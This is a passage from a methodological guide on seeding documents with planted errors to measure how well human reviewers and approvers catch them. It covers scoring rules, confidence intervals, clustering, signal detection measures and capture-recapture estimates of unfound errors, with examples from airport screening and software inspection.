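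One named person is responsible for removing the errors. In the library this might be the committee clerk, with a deputy. Starting again from the clean copy is safer than correcting the altered one by hand, particularly if the researcher changed a total to match a planted figure. The clerk can then add any real corrections the director made and use software to compare the result with the clean copy.

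The clerk also needs a way to stop the document. After the director signs the memo, it should go to the clerk rather than directly to the finance system, and no one should act on it until the clerk releases it. If the clerk is ill, the budget will be late, but that is better than releasing it with the wrong figures. Evans and colleagues similarly gave their added cases fictitious names and blocked them from any official interpretation.

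If the director signs a memo with a planted error saying that the grant runs until 2029, the director has not approved the correct memo, which says 2028. Someone has to show the director the corrected passage and ask for a new signature, just as the airport procedure makes the screener look at the bag again. Revealing the test at that point doesn't affect the result, because the director's first answer is already recorded, but it does make the next planted error easier to suspect. Tests on laws and official decisions need even stricter safeguards.

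Researchers shouldn't plant errors in a document that people are likely to act on before anyone signs it. A trial or an invented document is the better choice.

Reviewers who catch an error should hear about the test immediately, before they phone the grant-maker. Those who miss it can hear about it when they are asked to sign the clean copy. In either case, someone should show them the passage and ask what they made of it. Their answers are often useful, since the director, for example, may have noticed the date and assumed that the grant had been extended.

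Resentment probably depends a good deal on what happens after a miss. American screeners who fall below a monthly target for projected images must attend remedial training, according to the GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office. The covert tests it describes include a formal debriefing. Buser and colleagues mention airports that reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Such rewards and penalties give people a reason to hunt for the planted items and warn colleagues about them. An office that has planted only a handful of errors should report results for the group, because one missed date is too little evidence to judge an individual.

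### What counts as a catch

The scoring rules have to be ready before the first review arrives. In a simulated task that CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, describes, screeners who rejected a bag had to mark where the prohibited item was and choose "gun", "knife" or "IED", meaning a homemade bomb. A lucky rejection was therefore easy to tell apart from a real detection. Reviewers of documents rarely fill in a form like that, so the researcher has to decide how to treat whatever they write. These rules would do for the wrong grant date in the library's memo:

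| What the director does | Score |
|---|---|
| Writes that the letter gives 2028 and the memo gives 2029 | Catch |
| Changes 2029 to 2028 without a comment | Catch |
| Writes "Please check the dates" | Miss, recorded as a vague query |
| Objects to the sentence because the grant is too small | Miss |
| Passes on an assistant's note that the date is wrong | Catch for the office's review, recorded under the assistant's name |
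| Reports the date the day after signing | Miss, recorded as late |
| Sends the memo back because of page 1 and reads no further | No score for the grant date |

Silent corrections are easy to overlook, especially in live work, where people often fix a mistake without mentioning it. To find them, the scorer has to compare the version the director received with the version that came back. The last rule is more debatable. Leaving the error out is fairer to a director who had good reason to stop, but the study should then report how often this happened, because otherwise a reviewer could get a high score by rejecting everything difficult on page 1.

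Two people should score every review separately, without knowing who wrote it or whether it came from the trial or the live test. A scorer who expects experienced staff to do well may count "Are we sure about this grant?" as catching the error when a senior manager wrote it. If the scorers disagree, a third person can decide, but the researcher should report how often they disagreed. Frequent disagreement about one error usually means its entry in the register is too vague.

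### Clean copies

Some reviewers should receive the document without any planted errors. Suppose a looser rule counted any query about the grant date as a catch. If 12 of 20 reviewers queried the date in the altered memo, the detection rate would be 60%. But if 5 of another 20 queried it in the clean memo, about a quarter of reviewers apparently query the date even when it hasn't been altered. Scorers who don't know which copy each comment came from can't favour the altered copies.

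Clean copies also show whether a reviewer is good at finding errors or just quick to object. Buser explains that the two are easy to confuse in baggage screening, because a screener who becomes more willing to reject bags will catch more weapons but also stop more harmless luggage. Suppose one reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors and objects to 1 of 10 clean documents, while another catches 8 and objects to 5. The second has the higher detection rate, but unless some of the objections concerned natural errors, that reviewer also made someone check 5 correct documents, compared with 1 for the first.

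Threat image projection usually can't measure false alarms. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. The breast X-ray study could measure false alarms because it included 50 cases without cancer. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of these in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that they found some of the extra cancers in the laboratory because they were more willing to call a doubtful image abnormal.

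## Calculating a detection rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher plants one error in each of 20 documents, and the reviewers catch 7. The detection rate is 7/20, or 35%. The reviewers might have caught 5 or 10 of another 20 errors of the same kind, so the rate needs a margin of uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 studies. Here, the interval runs from about 18% to 57%.

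The reviewers may therefore catch fewer than one error in five, or more than half. The result doesn't show which, but it makes a true rate of 80% very unlikely, which may be all the organisation needs to know. The interval accounts only for chance, not for any difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors.

### The Wilson interval

The 18% and 57% come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If reviewers catch x of n planted errors, the interval is

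(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With x = 7 and n = 20, the part before the ± is 8.92/23.84, or 37.4%, and the part after it is 19.3 percentage points.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the normal or Wald interval, which is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. Here it gives 14% to 56%, close to the Wilson interval, but it is unreliable when reviewers catch very few errors or nearly all of them. For 1 catch out of 20, it gives −5% to 15%, while Wilson's gives 1% to 24%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the simpler interval shrinks to zero width when there are no catches. Twenty misses would then seem to prove that the reviewers never catch anything.

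The simple formula is inaccurate because it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true rate. Wilson's interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is 8.6 points at a true rate of 18% and 11.1 points at 57%, and 35% is about 1.96 standard errors from each. The interval therefore runs from about 18% to 57%, extending further above 35% than below it.

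A larger sample doesn't always make the simple formula more accurate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the formula's 95% intervals contain it 95.1% of the time with a sample of 17, but only 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. They recommend Wilson's interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. The Jeffreys interval for 7 out of 20 is 17% to 57%. After simulating samples of 15 to 100, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson's interval for yes-or-no results. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, for samples below 100.

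The formula also helps in deciding how many errors to plant. If the detection rate is near 50%, planting 20 errors gives a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. A margin of 10 points requires about 92 errors, and a margin of 5 points requires about 380.

### Runs of misses

A reviewer who misses every planted error has an observed detection rate of 0%, but the true rate may be much higher. If the reviewer catches each error with probability d, the chance of missing k errors in a row is (1 − d)^k. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for d gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

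d = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For planted errors it gives these limits:

| Misses in a row, with no catch | Highest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A common shortcut, 3/k, is close for 20 misses, at 15%, but much too high for 5, at 60%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as accurate for large samples. Some published tables use a stricter limit. The table in Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives 31% for a run of ten because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

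Five misses in a row are weak grounds for accusing a reviewer of not reading. If a calibration group catches 40% of errors like these, a careful reader would miss all five about 8% of the time. Among 30 careful approvers, two or three would probably miss all five and could be wrongly accused.

The 8% is also not the probability that a particular approver read the documents, because that probability depends on how common non-readers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approvers never read anything. All 50 miss the five errors, but so do about 74 of the 950 who read carefully, so only about 40% of the people with five misses are non-readers.

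Easier errors distinguish careful readers from non-readers with far fewer misses. If careful readers catch an error 90% of the time, a non-reader is 10 times as likely as a careful reader to miss it. For errors that careful readers catch 40% of the time, it takes five misses to reach a similar ratio, about 13. Kaur (2026) makes the general point about safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that finding nothing is informative only to the extent that the competing explanations predict different results.

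### Errors in the same document

These formulas assume that the results are independent, meaning that catching or missing one error doesn't change the chance of catching another. Five errors in one memo clearly violate this assumption. If the director never opened the memo, all five were missed for the same reason, and the run is really one miss. The upper bound on the detection rate is then closer to 95% than to 45%. Errors in separate documents are closer to independent, but if one person reviews them all, that person's skill and workload still affect every result.

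The standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results in each cluster, such as the errors in one memo or the errors one person reviewed, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. When ρ is 0, the results are independent, and when ρ is 1, each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. The number of results divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would carry the same information.

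Suppose 20 reviewers each read the same memo with five planted errors, and they make 35 of the 100 possible catches. If ρ, the correlation between results from the same reviewer, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 100 results carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. The 95% Wilson interval widens from 26%–45% to 24%–48%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that a second adjustment is necessary, because a small number of clusters (here, reviewers) also makes the spread between them uncertain. One way to adjust is to replace 1.96 in the Wilson formula with the t distribution's value for 20 reviewers, 2.09, which widens the interval to 23%–49%.

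It matters a lot how the researcher divides the errors among reviewers. With ρ still at 0.2, the same 100 results could be worth anything from 83 to 9:

| Arrangement | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reviewers, 2 errors each | 1.2 | 83 |
| 20 reviewers, 5 errors each | 1.8 | 56 |
| 5 reviewers, 20 errors each | 4.8 | 21 |
| 2 reviewers, 50 errors each | 10.8 | 9 |

Most values of ρ fall between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on groups of students. The value for approvers could easily be higher. If half of them never open the memo and the other half catch 70% of its errors, the overall rate is again 35%, but ρ is about 0.54. With five errors per approver, 100 results then give only as much precision as about 32 independent ones. A researcher who has no estimate of ρ can calculate the margin of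 error from the spread of the reviewers' individual detection rates.

Reviewers' results can also be similar because they all saw the same errors. If all 20 reviewers received the same five, one unusually hard error would lower everyone's score. The study might estimate the detection rate for those five errors precisely while leaving the rate for errors in general much less certain. Giving reviewers different sets of errors reduces this problem.

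AI benchmarks often have the same clustering problem, because they ask several questions about one passage of text. Miller proposed a correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks, the corrected intervals were still unreliable. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters worked at every sample size they tried. A seeded-error study with fewer than about 20 reviewers probably needs a statistician's help, or at least a cautious conclusion.

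### Skill and readiness to object

A detection rate alone reflects both a reviewer's ability to recognise errors and their readiness to object. Hofer and Schwaninger found that this readiness varied widely among 333 airport screeners. Individual screeners' alarm rates on bags with no projected image ranged from 0% to 19%, though some of those alarms may have been justified.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It supposes that every document arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that documents with errors arouse more on average. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for documents with errors and for clean ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes where the reviewer sets the threshold. If H is the detection rate and F is the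 false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In these formulas, z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates it. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling altered documents from clean ones. A negative c means the reviewer objects readily, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

Call the two reviewers from the earlier example about clean copies Anna and Ben. Each read 10 documents with one planted error and 10 clean ones, with these results:

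| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Anna's higher d′ suggests she is better at telling good documents from bad ones. If she objected more readily with the same sensitivity, she could catch 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of about 24%, half of Ben's. With only 10 documents of each kind, though, the difference of 0.7 in d′ has a margin of error of about ±1.8, so Ben could well be the more sensitive reviewer. With 100 of each and the same rates, the margin would be about ±0.6, and Anna's advantage would be fairly clear.

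The same calculation helps explain the breast X-ray study, in which radiologists caught 70% of cancers in the clinic and 88% in the laboratory, while their false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%. If their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer had stayed the same, a 27% false-alarm rate would have corresponded to a detection rate of about 77%. Greater readiness to flag an X-ray therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement. The estimate is rough because it relies on group averages and a small difference in false alarms.

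A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers usually add half a catch and half a miss to the counts before converting them. The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means that people tend to accept an AI system's advice, but when "yes" means objecting to a document, a negative c means that reviewers tend to object.

Reviewers may reasonably choose different thresholds. A false alarm on a memo wastes a few minutes, while a missed error could cost thousands of pounds, so a reviewer who objects readily may be the right one for that job. Reporting both d′ and c shows whether the organisation needs more skilled reviewers or just a different instruction about when to object.

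### How many errors it takes to judge one person

The best evidence on judging individuals comes from Buser and colleagues, whose airport data covered 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. The images varied in difficulty, and each screener saw a random selection, so some screeners would have had easier images than others.

Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many images it took for this luck to even out. For each half-year, they randomly divided every screener's results into two equal groups and calculated a detection rate for each group. They then measured how closely the two rates agreed across screeners and averaged the result over 10,000 random divisions. Close agreement means high reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so at a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% of the variation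 is measurement error.

More images give higher reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. For example, raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a test about 3.9 times as long. The formula's predictions closely matched the airport's data.

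The screeners needed between 93 and 189 images each for a reliability of 0.7, depending on the half-year. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. For a reliability of 0.9, screeners needed between 357 and 728 images each. The average screener saw 345 in half a year, and no screener saw as many as 728 in the last half-year.

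The number rose over time because of a ceiling effect. As average detection rates climbed towards and past 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, making good screeners harder to tell from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, but the data couldn't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

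Hofer and Schwaninger had found a similar pattern twenty years earlier. For cabin bags, where screeners caught nearly all the projected images, reliability never exceeded 0.58, even with months of data. For checked luggage, 74 screeners worked with harder images, and reliability was above 0.9 with six months of data or more. The harder images probably helped, but each weapon was also always shown in the same bag, which removed some of the chance variation.

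A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, which used real prohibited items and involved about 470 of the screeners. A screener whose detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item, which would raise the average detection rate of 79% to about 85%. An earlier, much smaller study by another group found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this result considerably strengthens the evidence that scores on projected images predict detection of real items.

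The difficulty of the covert test mattered more than the screener's score. The odds of finding the item were about a third as high at the second level of complexity as in the simplest tests, and about an eighth as high at the third. Because real items were harder to catch than projected ones, a screener who scores 90% on projected images probably catches fewer than 90% of real weapons.

### Judging a group or an individual

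An office that plants one error a month for each approver would need almost eight years to plant 93 errors for each one. But the airport's numbers come from trained screeners who differed little from one another, and approvers may differ far more. If half of them never open any document and the other half catch 70% of the errors, planting eight errors per person, each in a separate document, would give a reliability of about 0.9. The large ρ that made the group's average so uncertain also makes individuals easier to tell apart.

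Conclusions about a group are much easier to support than conclusions about one reviewer. In the example with 20 reviewers and five errors each, the interval for the group's rate was 23% to 49%, which is good evidence that its members miss more than half of such errors. A single reviewer in that group who caught two of the five would have an interval of 12% to 77%. The study could therefore justify changing the review process but not ranking the reviewers.

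A study can support a judgement about one person in two situations. Few offices will ever meet the conditions for the first. The person must have reviewed many different documents containing dozens or hundreds of errors in total, along with enough clean documents to measure false alarms, and the scores must have a reliability of at least 0.8.

The second needs only a few errors, but they must be so plain that careful readers almost never miss them. Suppose all 20 people in a calibration group catch an error of this kind. By the formula for runs, careful readers could still miss up to 14% of such errors. If misses in separate documents are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 careful approvers misses all three planted errors could be as high as 8%. With four planted errors, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

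A sensible minimum is therefore four missed plain errors, each in a separate document, before an organisation treats the misses as a finding about one approver. It may need more if the calibration group read in a trial, because careful people miss more in live work. If there are fewer misses, the organisation should ask the approver what happened and keep the name out of the report.

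## Estimating the errors that nobody found

When Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in 1972, he wanted to estimate how many natural errors a program still contained. Suppose a researcher plants 50 errors in a long report. A reviewer catches 30 of them, or 60%, and also finds 12 natural errors. If the reviewer finds natural errors at the same rate, the report originally had

12 × 50/30 = 20

natural errors, and 8 remain.

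Equal detectability is the assumption that the reviewer notices planted and real errors equally often. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a software reliability textbook whose authors considered Mills's method inaccurate because planted errors are much easier to find.

Even when planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, the estimate depends on luck. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977) compares the review to drawing balls from an urn. The red balls are planted errors, the white balls are natural ones, and the reviewer draws a handful blindfolded. If the urn holds N balls and t of them are red, the probability that a handful of s balls contains exactly c red ones is

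P(c) = C(t, c) × C(N − t, s − c) / C(N, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. In the example, t is 50, s is 42 (the 30 planted and 12 natural errors that the reviewer found) and c is 30, so only N is unknown. The observed result is most likely when N is about 70, which again means 50 planted errors and 20 natural ones.

In 1981 Joe Duran and John Wiorkowski showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. Under the hypergeometric model, the 95% interval in the example runs from 14 to 33 natural errors, so 2 to 21 could remain, and the upper figure is more than the reviewer found. The interval is wide even with 50 planted errors, and it still assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to detect.

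### Using a second reviewer instead of planted errors

Suppose two people separately review a report with no planted errors. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer's 20 errors can serve as the planted ones. The second reviewer found 10 of them, or half. If the second reviewer's 15 errors are also half of all the errors in the report, the total is 30. Together the two reviewers found 25 different errors, so 5 remain.

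In general, suppose there are N errors, and the reviewers find each one with probabilities p and q. On average the first reviewer finds a = Np errors and the second finds b = Nq. If their searches are independent, they have c = Npq errors in common. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c leaves N:

N = ab/c

Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It works like the count of tagged chub, except that the tagged fish come from a first catch in the same lake, which is why this family of methods is called capture-recapture. By 1949 demographers were using the same reasoning to estimate how many births and deaths were missing from official registers. In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya applied it to two proofreaders. If one finds a misprints, the other finds b, and c of these are found by both, the estimated number that both missed is (a − c)(b − c)/c. In the example, that is 10 ×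 5/10 = 5.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number of errors that both people find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a program with 100 errors in which two people find 25 each. They should have about six errors in common. If they have six, the estimate is 104, but with seven it is 89 and with four it is 156. If they have none, the formula divides by zero.

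In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a correction for small samples:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

For 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, it gives 29.5 instead of 30. The standard error is the square root of

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c) / [(c + 1)²(c + 2)]

which is 3.4 here. The 95% interval would run from 23 to 36, but the reviewers have already found 25 errors, so the sensible range is 25 to 36.

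A researcher can use similar calculations to plan a study. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, if a program has about 150 errors and the researcher wants a standard error of about 30, each reviewer needs to find about 45. About 13 of these would be errors that the two reviewers both found. Few memos or short reports contain enough errors for this.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

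The overlap formula works even if one reviewer is better than the other, because p and q can differ, but it assumes that all errors are equally easy to find.

Take a document with 40 errors. Both reviewers find each of 20 easy errors with probability 0.9 and each of 20 hard ones with probability 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy errors and 2 hard ones, or 20 in total. The number they have in common is, on average,

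20 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 16.4

The formula therefore gives 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24 errors, when there are really 40.

The estimate of how many errors remain is even worse. The two reviewers together find 23.6 errors on average, and the formula puts the number they missed at less than one. They have actually missed 16.4, nearly all of them hard. Their findings overlap heavily because they have found almost all the easy errors, and a large overlap makes the formula's estimate low.

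There is a simple formula for the size of this effect when both reviewers have the same chance of finding any particular error. The estimate comes out at roughly

N / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their average. Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so CV² is 0.64 and the estimate is 40/1.64, or 24. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, CV² would be only 0.04, and the estimate would be about 4% too low. Moderate differences in difficulty do little harm, but large ones are disastrous.

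A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. If the two reviewers each find 20 errors, 16 of them in common, Chapman's formula gives 24.9, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 27. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors that are hard to find, so it is narrow and misses the true number.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a document contains 20 errors in its figures and 20 omissions, and each of two reviewers specialises in one kind. If each finds 90% of the errors in their own speciality and 10% of the others, they have only 3.6 errors in common on average, and the formula gives 111 errors instead of 40. An organisation that gives its reviewers different things to look for shouldn't use the overlap between them to estimate the total. But reviewers usually find the same errors easy, so underestimates are more common.

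Estimating the number of errors separately for each level of difficulty would solve the problem in principle. For the easy errors the calculation is 18 × 18/16.2 = 20, and for the hard ones it is 2 × 2/0.2 = 20, both correct. In practice, the reviewers would have no hard error in common about four times out of five, and the calculation would then require dividing by zero. Someone would also have to know which errors were hard.

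Planted errors give an accurate estimate only if their mix of easy and hard errors matches that of the natural errors. For example, there might be 40 natural errors, half easy to find and half hard, of which a reviewer finds 20. If the planted errors are also half easy and half hard, the reviewer catches 50% of them, and Mills's method gives the correct total of 40 (20 ÷ 0.5). If the planted errors are all easy, the reviewer catches 90% of them, and the estimate is only 22 (20 ÷ 0.9).

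### Models for larger groups

Researchers at Bell Labs brought capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. In an inspection, several people read a design or a program separately before meeting to compare what they found. Some companies had judged inspections by whether the number of errors found was normal for that kind of document, but a low number could mean either a good document or a poor inspection. The researchers hoped that the overlap between the inspectors' findings would show which. They didn't know how many errors their documents contained, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

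With more than two inspectors, there is enough information to relax some of the assumptions. Researchers borrowed four standard models from biology:

| Model | Reviewers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | All equally good at finding errors | All equally easy to find |
| Mt | Some better than others | All equally easy to find |
| Mh | All equally good at finding errors | Some easier than others |
| Mth | Some better than others | Some easier than others |

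In the model names, t stands for time, because biologists catch more animals on some days than on others, and h stands for heterogeneity. Lincoln–Petersen is the two-reviewer version of Mt.

A model is only a set of assumptions, so a researcher also needs an estimator, a formula that estimates the total number of errors from the reviewers' lists. The two most common estimators for Mh are the jackknife and Chao's estimator. Both rely on the number of errors that only one reviewer found. If there are many of these, there are probably others that everyone missed.

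Let D be the number of different errors that k reviewers found, f₁ the number that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. The simplest version of the jackknife is

N = D + f₁(k − 1)/k

and Chao's estimator is

N = D + f₁²/(2f₂)

Suppose four reviewers find 30 different errors. Of these, 12 were each found by only one reviewer, and another 6 by exactly two. The jackknife gives an estimated total of 30 + 12 × 3/4 = 39 errors, and Chao's estimator gives 30 + 144/12 = 42.

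The jackknife and Chao's estimator both do better than Lincoln–Petersen with the 20 easy and 20 hard errors. Four reviewers would find about 27 of the 40 on average. With the average counts, the jackknife gives about 31 and Chao's estimator about 36. Both estimates are still too low, but they show that a substantial number of errors remain. Chao derived the formula as a lower bound, which is a good way to read it.

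### How the estimates compared with known totals

Testing these formulas requires documents with a known number of errors. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals read specifications for computer systems. The eight versions of the documents each contained 15 to 29 known errors. Developers had originally made these errors, and the experimenters put them back. Six to eight people read each version.

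The researchers then formed every possible group of two, three, four, five and six readers, and calculated each formula's estimate from each group's lists. Six readers, for example, make 20 groups of three. This produced hundreds of simulated inspections from a small amount of real reading, though many shared the same readers.

Most of the estimates were too low. With two readers, the median jackknife estimate was 52% below the true total, and the standard estimate for Mt was 45% below it. With three readers, these figures were 28% and 34%. The models that allow for easy and hard errors performed reasonably only with four or more readers, with a median error of 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between readers as well didn't help much, perhaps because the readers were all experienced professionals.

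If an estimate of the total number of errors is off by 10%, the implied number of unfound errors can be off by much more. If a document has 30 errors and the reviewers find 24, 6 remain. An estimate of 27 total errors is only 10% too low, but it implies that 3 remain, which is half the true number.

Chao's estimators were often closer on average than the jackknife, but they were occasionally far off. One estimate from three readers was 15 times the true total. Chao's estimator for Mh also fails if no error appears on exactly two lists, which happened in about a fifth of the simulated inspections with four readers and fewer than 12 errors. Briand and colleagues therefore recommended the jackknife, with at least four experienced reviewers.

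They also tried correcting the estimates using past results. For example, if estimates from two reviewers are usually half the true total, the correction doubles them. This also doubles their random error, which makes the variance four times as large. For the jackknife with two reviewers, the correction multiplied the variance by 3.7. The same correction also didn't suit every document. It made some nearly correct estimates much too high and left the worst underestimates too low.

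Others tried dividing the errors into groups by how many people had found them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995), using texts with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The ordinary estimate was too low. Separating the errors that more than 40% of readers had found from the rest raised it, though not enough. Separating those that only one reader had found made it too high. The estimate therefore depended on the cutoff, which an office without results from earlier inspections would have to guess. Runeson and Wohlin used such results to choose the cutoff in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (1998), and got significantly better estimates for programs.

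### Two reviewers

Few organisations can have four people read the same document independently, so it matters how badly the method does with two. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of a document with 30 errors. They created 48 conditions by varying the inspectors' skill, the proportion of hard errors and how hard those errors were, and ran each condition 1,000 times.

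The researchers examined whether the estimates would lead to the right decision about inspecting a document again. In one test, a document needed a new inspection if the first had found less than 57% of its errors, the average for code inspections in earlier studies. Chapman's formula performed best. It was the only one of the six estimators that always produced an answer, and it generally led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

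When Chapman's formula was used to decide whether an inspection had found at least 57% of the errors, it led to the right decision less than 70% of the time in 40 of the 48 conditions, and less than half the time in 29. It was always right when two skilled inspectors read a document with only easy errors. When 20 of the 30 errors were hard, the same two inspectors found about 41% of the errors on average, but the formula led to the wrong decision in 98% of the runs, nearly always by indicating that the inspection had been good enough.

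Part of the problem is that the formula gives low estimates when reviewers find very little. If two reviewers each find two errors, with none in common, the inspection needs repeating, but the formula gives an estimate of 3 × 3/1 − 1 = 8 errors, whether the document contains 10 or 100.

El-Emam and Laitenberger considered Chapman's formula reasonable for two inspectors, while Briand and colleagues advised against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it had worked in the same setting before. The simulation results fit the more cautious advice better. It makes sense to have someone else read the document when two reviewers find few of the same errors, but a large overlap is a poor reason to stop reviewing.

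In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) observed that most research on software inspections had concentrated on single estimates, and argued that intervals were preferable because they give more information. Researchers should report intervals, but an interval is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, as the case of easy and hard errors showed.

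### Fitting a curve

Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson proposed a more visual approach, the detection profile method, in 1998. The researcher draws a bar for each error, as tall as the number of reviewers who found it, and arranges the bars from tallest to shortest. The researcher then fits a falling exponential curve to the bars and extends it to the right. The estimated total number of errors is the last position where the curve is at least half a reviewer high.

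*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) shows how this can go wrong. In one inspection from the NASA data, reviewers found 13 of 15 errors, each of them found by at least two people. The last bar was therefore still fairly tall, and the curve continued far beyond it, to an estimate of about 28 errors. Using a straight line in such cases helped, but the improved method was still no more accurate than the best capture-recapture models.

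The researchers then combined the approaches, using the curve or line when it fitted the bars closely and the jackknife otherwise. The combined method was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme estimates, at least with four or more reviewers. But they developed and tested the rule on the same four documents, so it may work less well on other documents.

By 2004 researchers had published many evaluations of capture-recapture for inspections, most of which favoured the jackknife, but few accounts of anyone using capture-recapture in practice. The exceptions included telecommunications projects, and a German insurance company had tried the detection profile method. More recently, software testers have applied related formulas to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program generated inputs to see if it breaks. In 2021 Marcel Böhme and two colleagues studied how to estimate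 the risk that a fuzzer that has found no bugs would find one if it ran a little longer. Fuzzers can try millions of inputs, so they produce far more data than a few people reading a document.

### Asking the reviewers

A method that takes much less work is to ask reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. If a reviewer found 6 errors and thinks this was 75% of them, the implied total is 8.

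El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tried this with 30 software developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. During a training session, each developer looked for errors in one of three pieces of the company's code, which contained 8, 10 and 11 known errors. The median error of the resulting estimates was zero.

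The overestimates and underestimates balanced, so the method had no general bias, but any one developer's estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter or more. A quarter of the estimates were at least 25% too low, and another quarter were at least 21% too high. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, was far too modest and produced an extremely high estimate.

The result is still impressive compared with the estimates from two NASA readers, which were typically around half the true total. But the people, documents and number of errors all differed, and El Emam and colleagues didn't calculate capture-recapture estimates for their own data. They cite a 1985 study in which code readers also judged their own performance well. The correlation between the share of errors the readers thought they had found and the share they had actually found was 0.79.

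The Bosch developers had also just spent time searching for errors, and they had little to gain by exaggerating. El Emam and colleagues warn that people may inflate their estimates when a project is late. An approver who hasn't read a document can also claim to have found every error. The question takes only seconds, so it is worth asking, but the answers need checking, and planted errors are a good way to check them. If a reviewer claims to have found 90% of the errors but caught only 4 of 10 planted ones, the claim is probably wrong.

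### When to plant errors and when to use overlap

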